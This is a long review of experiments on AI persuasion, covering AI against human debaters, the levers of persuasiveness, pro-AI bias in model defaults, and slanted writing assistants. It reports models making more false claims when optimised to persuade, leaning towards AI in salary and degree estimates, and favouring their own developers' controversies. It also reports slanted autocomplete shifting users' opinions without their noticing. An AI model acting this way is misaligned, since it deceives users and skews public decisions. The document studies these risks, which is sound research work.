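The researchers compared the AI with a random group of laypeople and three groups of skilled persuaders. The first group was 87 of the best performers from a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they wanted to argue, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and competed for a £1,000 prize for the most persuasive. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically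 held some 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and even the largest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

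The contest's format suited the AI. Debaters and canvassers mostly practise by speaking, but here they had to type to strangers. They could not paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer who could paste in ready-made answers would do better, though perhaps not by 4.6 points.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second attempt after two four-hour coaching sessions. A purpose-built tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They came out writing longer messages with 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance, and AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1. (The 6.0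 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment.)

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (±1.7).

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than humans because it provides more information. The handicap cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.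 After adjusting for that number, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

The handicap experiment is strong evidence that speed and length matter. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because the researchers counted the claims afterwards rather than varying their number at random. They also cannot tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

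Which of these is right affects whether people persuaded by a chatbot have reason to reconsider when they learn how it persuaded them. A parent who finally heard the argument that answers her worry has no reason to, but a parent who was impressed by the number of claims does, once she learns that the same system could have produced as many for the other side.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found some contrary evidence in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave four models from 2025 an instruction to argue from facts and evidence, which had worked well in earlier research, but it made no overall difference to persuasiveness. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1 became much less so, with the shift in support falling from 17.1 to 12.7 pp. This does not refute the volume explanation, because an instruction only indirectly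 changes how much information a model delivers, but it does show that telling a model to use more facts will not reliably make it more persuasive.

### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

That instruction came from a larger set of experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

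Model size mattered less than one might expect. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add 1.6 percentage points. Post-training, when a developer later adjusts how the model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 percentage points.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would move the listener most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's open Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive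 conversations gave no clear gain.

Among eight sets of instructions, the one that told the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions based on respected human techniques did worse than the plain one. These techniques included deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length, and recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

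Knowing a participant's starting view, and in some conditions their age, politics and other details, made models only 0.4 percentage points more persuasive on average. This counts against the idea that AI is dangerous because it can tailor a message to each voter's profile. Conversation helped much more. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading one of its messages. What people type during a chat seems to help a persuader more than their profile does.

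The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI system against professional fact-checkers, then used it to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average.

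The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. This is mildly reassuring, since a persuader gains nothing by lying on purpose. But it also means that a company could make a model less truthful by training it to persuade, even with no wish to deceive anyone.

In the later contest with the debaters, participants were poor at noticing when a source was unreliable, an ability that sceptics about AI persuasion rely on listeners to have. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the participant felt that her partner had lied or made things up. But these were single conversations with strangers, and people may become better judges of a source they use every day and sometimes catch in an error.

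### From a changed mind to a signature

Changing an answer on a scale requires no commitment, so stated attitudes may be a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and an email address on a separate page. Persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over neutral chats in the first study and by 19.7 points in the second.

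The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second study, facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least of eight approaches, by 16.2 percentage points. An instruction that let the model mix every technique raised it by 23.7 points. Neither study found a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one and eight in the other, they could have missed a modest one.

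A likely reason is that persuading and mobilising reach different people. The models changed opinions mostly among participants who did not yet support the cause, and got signatures mostly from those who already supported it. The volume of information may therefore explain why AI is good at changing opinions, but not why it is good at getting people to act.

The fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts also measured action, by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers chose that charity because the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence.

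Giving away part of a pound received ten minutes earlier is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either persuader. But signing a petition or responding to a public consultation is also a small commitment. A conversation might get as many people to sign as Facebook's button did in India, and they might sign with more conviction.

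### How far one conversation could move a population

Some of the change in opinion lasts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up survey in September 2026 reached 2,782 participants from the contest with experts, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

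Suppose a campaign gets one person in ten to have such a conversation with AI a month before a decision. The conversation moves people by 12.9 pp (the laypeople's effect of 4.7 plus AI's lead of 8.2), and about 40% of that remains after a month. Averaged over the whole population, the remaining shift would be roughly 0.5 pp.

12.9 × 0.4 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5 pp

Average opinion in the population would move by about half a point on a 0–100 scale, or about 0.2 points if the decision came ten months after the conversations. This calculation takes the size of the effect from one study and its persistence from another, and the two studies used different models. The estimate is also for attitudes rather than votes, so a half-point shift could mean that nobody changed sides or that a few people did so completely.

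The one-in-ten figure is invented, and changing it to one in a hundred would reduce the result from half a point to a twentieth of a point.

### The price of a conversation

Some researchers therefore think that exposure limits AI persuasion more than skill does. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get Americans to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. In their own experiment, about 5 percentage points of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs $74. Paying people a dollar to talk lowered this to $53, and using a paid survey site lowered it to $48. They estimated that gaining a supporter through YouTube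 advertisements costs $100.

Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots are cheaper than the advertisement depends on unequal assumptions. They assumed that chatbots would keep all of their experimental effect in real life, but that the advertisement would keep only 1% because people look away. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median, the same arithmetic gives about $7 per supporter for the advertisement, which makes the chatbots roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

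AI persuasion is also hard to scale because few people choose to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing it to half of all American adults would gain about 57,000 supporters. Newer models only partly solve this problem, because people still have to be willing to talk to them. Chen, Kalla and Le found that 2025 models raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, about one and a half times the 13.5 points for a campaign video.

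A campaign that uses AI may also annoy people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about, from the side they disagreed with. On seven-point scales, people rated contact from an AI chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than contact from a human, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower, but they were just as willing to take part.

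So the dislike may damage a campaign's reputation more than it shrinks the audience, though agreeing to a hypothetical chat is easier than having a real one. Knowing that the speaker is a machine also doesn't seem to make its arguments less persuasive. In the 2025 cost study, chatbots that introduced themselves as AI changed as many minds as those that claimed to be human.

The main reply to the argument about exposure is that hundreds of millions of people already choose to use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. The company whose chatbot they use doesn't have to buy advertisements to start these conversations, but an outside campaign still has to lure voters to a chatbot of its own.

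The 13-point figure does not carry over to these everyday conversations, because the models in the experiments were instructed to persuade and a chatbot consulted for advice usually is not. An unintended slant would probably have a smaller effect in each conversation but reach far more people, and reach them repeatedly. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

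### Do the results extend to opinions about AI?

None of the main results is about AI policy. The two American studies covered tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. Most of the petitions were about issues such as nuclear weapons, voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The 707 issues tested in 2025 covered British politics, so a few may have involved technology, but the findings are averages over all of them. The findings from the contest with experts are also averages, over ten positions.

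The case in these experiments that comes closest to a judgment about AI is a petition from the civil liberties group Liberty against facial recognition, which relies on AI. It shows that models will argue against a use of AI when told to. But a view on facial recognition is different from a view on whether to keep AI tutors or how to regulate the companies that make them, so applying these experiments to judgments about AI requires an inference.

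The effect on judgments about AI could be larger or smaller than on other issues. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat greater among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp compared with 5.4), and many people know less about AI policy than about immigration. But people might discount a chatbot's case for chatbots. Participants in the contest with the experts had little reason to do so, since nobody told them what they were talking to and the AI had no obvious stake in the topic. In a better test, participants would know that their partner was an AI, and it would argue about AI.

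### If both sides have the same AI

Opposing advocates might cancel each other out. If the tutoring company and the teachers both got the same residents to talk to equally good models, one model might push opinion up by 13 points and the other might push it back down. This is plausible but untested, because the experiments gave each participant only one advocate.

Both sides of a debate may be able to get a persuasive model fairly easily, since the small Llama model that caught up with GPT-4o is free to download, but the side with more money can still pay for conversations with more people. Even two equally good campaigns would not fully cancel out if AI mostly gets signatures from people who already agree. Each campaign would bring out its own supporters, and the side with more supporters who had not yet acted would gain.

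Even a perfect balance between the sides could deprive the better-supported side of an advantage it ought to have. If people respond to the number of claims and cannot tell the true ones from the false, a weak case with 37 claims may look as good as a strong case with 37. But each side would have a reason to point out the other's errors, which no one did for the participants in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could even leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is compared with the campaigning it replaces.

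Like McKenna, they think suppliers have power even when users have equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a model argues forcefully for AI tutors and hesitantly against them, the tutoring company has an advantage over the teachers even if both have identical subscriptions. A developer may have no strong preference about the minimum wage, but the rules for AI affect its own business.

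Teachers who noticed the difference could switch to a rival company's model or run an open one themselves. But a resident who asks the chatbot already on her phone a quick question would have no other answer to compare with the one she gets.

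## What chatbots say about AI when nobody asks them to persuade

That resident gets the model's default output, including any unintended lean. Researchers have found default leans on many political subjects, and some have looked for a lean in favour of AI itself. They have learned more about what models write than about how that writing affects people's opinions of AI.

### Advice, salaries and degrees

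Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. By pro-AI bias they mean a systematic tendency to rate AI above other plausible options. The models could not search the web and had no instructions to favour anything. (The figures here come from the paper's current version and differ from those of January 2026.)

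The researchers first wrote 100 open-ended requests for advice about investment, study, careers and start-ups, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?", and asked for five ranked recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually at the top, with a mean rank of 1.23 when it was included. Nearly every list about study or start-ups included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

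Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often a good adviser would recommend AI. AI may well be one of the five best things to study in 2026. The wording of the questions also made AI a more likely answer. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and other researchers have found that models recommend AI more often when asked this way. To show bias, the team needed questions whose correct answers were on record.

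The researchers used the US Labor Department's files on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. Each file gives a job title and a prevailing wage, the going rate for that kind of work. The researchers matched 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles to 1,002 jobs without them, in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models estimated each job's annual salary from its title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions.

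Take an invented pair that follows the study's averages, a software developer and a machine learning engineer who match on all these points.

| | Software developer | Machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Wage on record | $100,000 | $102,700 |
| Model's estimate | $103,500 | $114,000 |
| Overestimate | 3.5% | 11.0% |

The model overestimates both salaries, but it overestimates the engineer's by 7.5 percentage points more. Other differences between the jobs might explain this gap, so the researchers also swapped the titles. Changing only the developer's title to "machine learning engineer" would raise the estimate from $103,500 to about $114,000. Across 495 real pairs, the AI title raised the estimate by an average of 10.2%, although the recorded wages for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher.

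The wage records may make this bias look larger than it is. The Labor Department usually bases a prevailing wage on occupation, area and experience level, not job title. Two matched jobs could therefore have almost the same prevailing wage even if employers paid the engineer much more. Some of the 7.5 points could reflect accurate knowledge of the market.

A test on college programmes avoids this problem because the answer is a count. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models how many degrees and certificates particular American programmes had awarded in a year. They compared AI programmes with programmes in related fields, such as computer science, networking and cybersecurity, so a general bias in favour of technology could not explain a difference. The models overestimated the AI programmes by 28% more than the others. If a model correctly estimated 20 awards for a computing programme,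 it would typically estimate about 26 for an AI programme that had also made 20.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The difference fell to 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so new programmes account for part of it. Of the individual years, only 2024 showed a clear difference. The difference also varied widely between models, from 7% for Qwen3.6-27B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5, and for five of the 11 it could be due to chance. But all 11 favoured AI on both salaries and degrees.

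### Attitudes to AGI and a taste for AI writing

Models also seem to favour AI in opinion surveys. Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, compared survey answers from humans and models. The models were more positive about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. But survey answers are a poor guide to what a model writes for its users. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) point out in *IssueBench* that models often take one position on a multiple-choice question and another when they write freely.

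A model can also favour text that a model wrote, whatever the text is about. In *AI-AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a human and the other by a model. The effect was strongest for products. GPT-4 preferred the item with the AI-written description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges, according to heise's *AI systems prefer their own texts*. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because models tend to pick the first option.

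The human judges served to check whether the AI descriptions were simply better. That check works only if people judge quality well, but a model might respond to something useful that a shopper skims over. The cause is still unknown, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

If newer models share the preference, a council that uses AI to pick out the most convincing letters from residents might end up favouring those written with a chatbot. Both sides can use chatbots, so this would disadvantage residents who write their own letters, and opponents of AI are probably over-represented among them.

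### Essays about AI are mostly balanced

The best evidence against a general pro-AI lean comes from Röttger and colleagues. They collected writing requests that people had sent to chatbots, removed the subject of each one, and combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 political issues. Another model sorted the answers by whether they were for, against or neutral. In late 2024, on 180 of the 212 issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's answers about the issue took the same position, and on 111 of those issues that position was for or against. But "the societal impact of AI" was among the five issues on which it was most consistently neutral, along with the ethics of abortion.

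This can be consistent with the results on salaries and degrees. An essay about AI's effect on society is plainly about a controversy, and developers try to make their models balanced about controversies. A question about what a job pays does not look like one, so a lean can go unnoticed. (Most of the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested are also much newer, so models may simply have changed.)

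If this explanation is right, a resident who asks for the arguments for and against AI tutors will probably get a fair list. But if she asks how to help her son, who has fallen behind in mathematics, the first suggestion may be an AI tutor, and she has less reason to look for a slant because she didn't ask about AI.

A model's default lean can also affect what it writes when told which side to take. Models usually argued the side they were given, but the more positive GPT-4o-mini was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text about it. On 86 of the issues, its negative texts consistently conceded something to the other side. A model that leaned towards AI tutors might therefore write a milder letter for the teachers than for the tutoring company.

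Asking a second chatbot may not give a user a very different view. The eight models that Röttger and colleagues tested leaned almost the same way on most issues. The clearest exceptions were about Chinese politics, where Qwen, a model developed in China, wrote more favourably about the country's political system than the others did.

### Where a pro-AI lean could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them. Models learn from public writing, much of it hype, that increasingly associates AI with growth and innovation. Developers then tell the models that they are AI assistants and train them on human ratings that reward answers that seem helpful, ambitious or agreeable. Text from today's models also ends up on the web, where later models learn from it, so a passing association could become permanent.

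All 11 models favour AI, which suggests that training text is a large part of the explanation. The models come from rival companies in several countries, but they learned from much of the same material. Swapping the job titles also raised salary estimates by similar amounts in the models anyone can download (10.5%) and the four closed commercial ones (9.5%).

However, all of these companies develop AI, so they also share an interest in its success. A company could leave a pro-AI bias in place without meaning to, if it checks its model for racial and political bias but never checks whether it overrates AI. Testing the same model before and after post-training would help, because a bias that was there before post-training must have come from the text.

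### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on neutrality. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission. The models should take an objective point of view by default, and they may not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

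Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and must not have hidden agendas. Claude may consider harm that its behaviour could do to Anthropic, but otherwise should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. If it would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should help in the same way with one about Anthropic.

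These rules deal with agendas, but a model can lean by default without one. A model that overstates an engineer's salary is simply inaccurate, and it takes thousands of matched records to notice that such errors favour AI. A well-meant rule can even cause a lean. Röttger and colleagues found that models overwhelmingly supported same-sex marriage, matching Democratic but not Republican voters. They suggest that this may be because developers trained the models to "encourage fairness and kindness", a phrase from the 2024 Model Spec, and not because Democrats support same-sex marriage.

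*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models discuss controversies about their own makers, which the rules cover more directly. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all tended to treat their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies', and the probability of such a result by chance was below one in 100,000. In one example, DeepSeek's model answered that an allegation against DeepSeek did not by itself justify more regulation of the company. In another, OpenAI's model advised someone to respond to an incident by changing how they checked AI output instead of making it "an OpenAI scandal".

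Either answer might be reasonable on its own, so the evidence of bias comes from comparing how models treat different companies. Shared training text does not easily explain the pattern, because it should push every model in the same direction about any one company. Something specific to each developer is probably involved. A company may have trained its model to be loyal, or the loyalty may be a side effect of teaching the model who made it. *Corporate Loyalty* also considers emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

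This evidence on default leans bears most directly on AI policy, because people deciding whether to regulate AI companies need to know what those companies have done wrong. But it measures only what the models write, not how that affects what readers think.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments on other topics show that people can adopt a slant they did not ask for. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published one of the largest in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (described in Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Participants wrote a short essay in an online editor that offered to complete their sentences, as many email programs do. The researchers had set the suggestions to favour one side.

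Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The participant could press tab to accept the words or keep typing.

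In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect, so the information alone cannot explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the participants wrote. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant took the left-wing side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and the right-wing side on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not move.

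About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the first experiment, even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words moved towards its position. That shift is weaker evidence than the main result, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways.

The researchers offer three possible explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, they may have inferred their opinions from it, or the suggestions may have made one side's arguments easier to remember. The third explanation most easily fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since it does not require them to have used the assistant's words.

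The slant in these experiments was deliberate, unlike a chatbot's default lean. But nobody told the participants that the assistant was meant to persuade them, and they had come to write rather than debate.

Several members of the team had already run a similar experiment about a technology. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued it was, and others had one that argued it was not. The assistant affected both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. This is good evidence that a writing tool can change how people judge a technology, although the participants were judging social media, not the AI that produced the suggestions.

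Writing also helps people work out what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines how an AI assistant brings new ideas into a text, cites evidence that people who write with AI take mental shortcuts and learn less from writing than they usually would. A resident who asks a chatbot to help with her letter to the council might therefore adopt the chatbot's opinion and understand the question less thoroughly.

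### A lean in ordinary summaries

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of bias that the researchers had not requested. The 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. One group read text from Wikipedia. Another read summaries that GPT-4o wrote when told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote when told to give them a liberal or a conservative slant. All of the AI summaries were factually accurate.

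Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, and readers of summaries that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal slant averaged 3.67. Relative to Wikipedia, the default summaries had about half as much effect as the slanted ones.

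A difference of 0.1 on this scale equals about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the same conversion, the biased writing assistant moved people by almost 12 points, close to the 13 points that AI achieved in the contest with human experts. The topics and designs are too different for an exact comparison, but a default lean appears to have a much smaller effect than a deliberate one.

Even the 2.5-point difference is not very certain. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect. The comparison does show that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with slightly different opinions, and that a reader who checks only the facts won't find out why. It can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia is closer to neutral.

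### Why one warning failed and another worked

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tested whether warnings would help, telling some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion.

Six months later, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reported a warning that did help. The researchers had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two studies, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%.

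The result has not yet been peer-reviewed. It was clear in the first study, on housing policy, but borderline in the smaller second one, which covered 15 political questions. In the second study, some people also learned which way the model would argue, and this made no clear difference. The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

The results most likely differ because people were doing different things when the AI influenced them. In a conversation, the AI is a separate speaker whom people can decide to distrust. A writing assistant's suggestion appears as the next words of the writer's own sentence, and the writer may not think of it as someone else's argument.

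*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* gives this explanation some support. In its three experiments, people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Warnings generally reduced how often people copied the mistakes. In the third experiment, though, a warning helped people mainly when they later worked alone, and did not stop them from following the AI's wrong suggestions while they were still using it. According to Science News, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, as a precaution.

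The wording of the warning may also have mattered. Orchinik and Rand told people that a model might have a motive, which gives them a reason to be suspicious of good arguments as well as bad facts. Science News compares the earlier warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, but Naaman described telling people outright that the AI would be biased. If Naaman's description is right, wording is unlikely to be the main explanation. The writing experiment, which divided 1,097 people among several conditions, may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Finding out which explanation is right would require testing the same warning in both settings.

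Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. The model was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. It was less persuasive to people who had first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the other political party. If the economists are right, the warning made those people less likely to correct a mistaken view.

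It is harder to warn people about a chatbot's default lean than about a deliberate persuasion campaign. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before a single conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would probably stop reading such a notice within a week. The notice would also be partly wrong, because nobody has told the chatbot to persuade its user, although the sentence about emphasising one side could still apply.

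### From slanted answers to opinions on AI policy

None of these studies tests whether a model's own lean towards AI changes what its users think about AI policy. Trabelsi and colleagues also leave the effect on users' career and study decisions to future research. The experiments that measured opinions were about subjects such as school tests, strikes and social media.

The effect on policy opinions could be small. A person can believe that AI jobs pay well and still want strict rules for AI companies, or even want stricter rules because the industry seems powerful. A slightly optimistic salary estimate is also unlikely to change the firm opinions about AI that many people have formed through their own work.

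Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning parents either an ordinary chatbot for homework questions or a version that recommends AI tools no more often than the evidence justifies. After a month, they could ask both groups whether the schools should keep the AI tutors. They would need a large sample, since an effect of two or three points is hard to detect.

Even that experiment could miss a slower effect. A student who chooses a degree in AI because a chatbot overestimated the salaries will later depend on the industry for a living. He may then oppose restrictions on it because they threaten his job, even if no chatbot gave him an opinion about regulation.

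## How five minutes with a chatbot changed whom people would confide in

Using AI can also change what people want from it, even when nothing it writes is slanted. The most direct experiments on this are about emotional support, which many people already get from chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT.

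### Asking for one listener and getting the other

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people want to do so again. They ran the same experiment twice with American participants, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in autumn 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026.

Each participant wrote a few sentences about an emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. She rated how supportive and non-judgmental an AI and a human stranger would each be as listeners, how good their advice would be, and how much she could trust each to keep a confidence. Then she said which she would prefer to talk to. Software assigned her one or the other at random, regardless of her preference, and told her which it was.

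The participant and the listener typed to each other for five minutes. The human listeners were other participants, given the same instructions as the AI to respond with support and empathy. Afterwards the participant rated the conversation and said whether she would share her next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger.

About two-thirds of the participants asked for the AI. They mostly expected it to judge them less than a human would, and to be about as supportive. Those who asked for a human expected a human to be much more supportive than the AI and no more judgmental.

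Of the people who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. Among people who had first asked for a human, those who talked to the AI were also more likely to switch to AI. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, the effect of past exposure to an option on the chance of choosing it again.

### Which group changed its mind

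The gap of 24.6 percentage points does not by itself show a move towards AI. The reported group sizes show how many people had asked for AI at the start.

| | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Talked to a human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human and then moved away from AI. The comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second offered "a human stranger", and because people may have switched in both directions even where the total barely changed. There was also no group that talked to nobody, so it is unclear how answers would have changed without a conversation.

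The two groups already differed by 5.5 points before they talked to anyone. That could be chance, but the random assignment was also imperfect. The software moved people to the AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes, and a technical mistake sent an entire batch of 50 people to the AI. The researchers later excluded 34 of them. These problems can't easily explain the main result, since it held separately among people who first chose the AI and those who first chose a human.

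People's beliefs about the listeners help to explain why their preferences changed. After talking to a human, participants rated humans as less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Fear of being judged had been the main reason for choosing AI, so the conversation removed that reason for many people. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Ratings of humans' emotional support showed no such gain, and people who had asked for a human found their partner less supportive than they had hoped.

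A person who always takes her troubles to a chatbot misses the chance to learn that a stranger would judge her less than she fears. Her preference for AI could last for years even if the chatbot does nothing to strengthen it.

### Who rated the AI more highly

Participants rated AI clearly above human listeners only if they had asked for AI. Those participants were 1.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, after talking to an AI than after talking to a human. People who had asked for a human but got an AI were slightly more satisfied than people who talked to humans, but they did not find the AI clearly more empathetic or enjoyable and were no more eager to continue.

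The AI did not seem to treat people who had wanted an AI differently from those who had not. Shi and colleagues had another model score the empathy in its messages, and the two groups' scores were almost identical. The difference apparently came from what people brought to the conversation.

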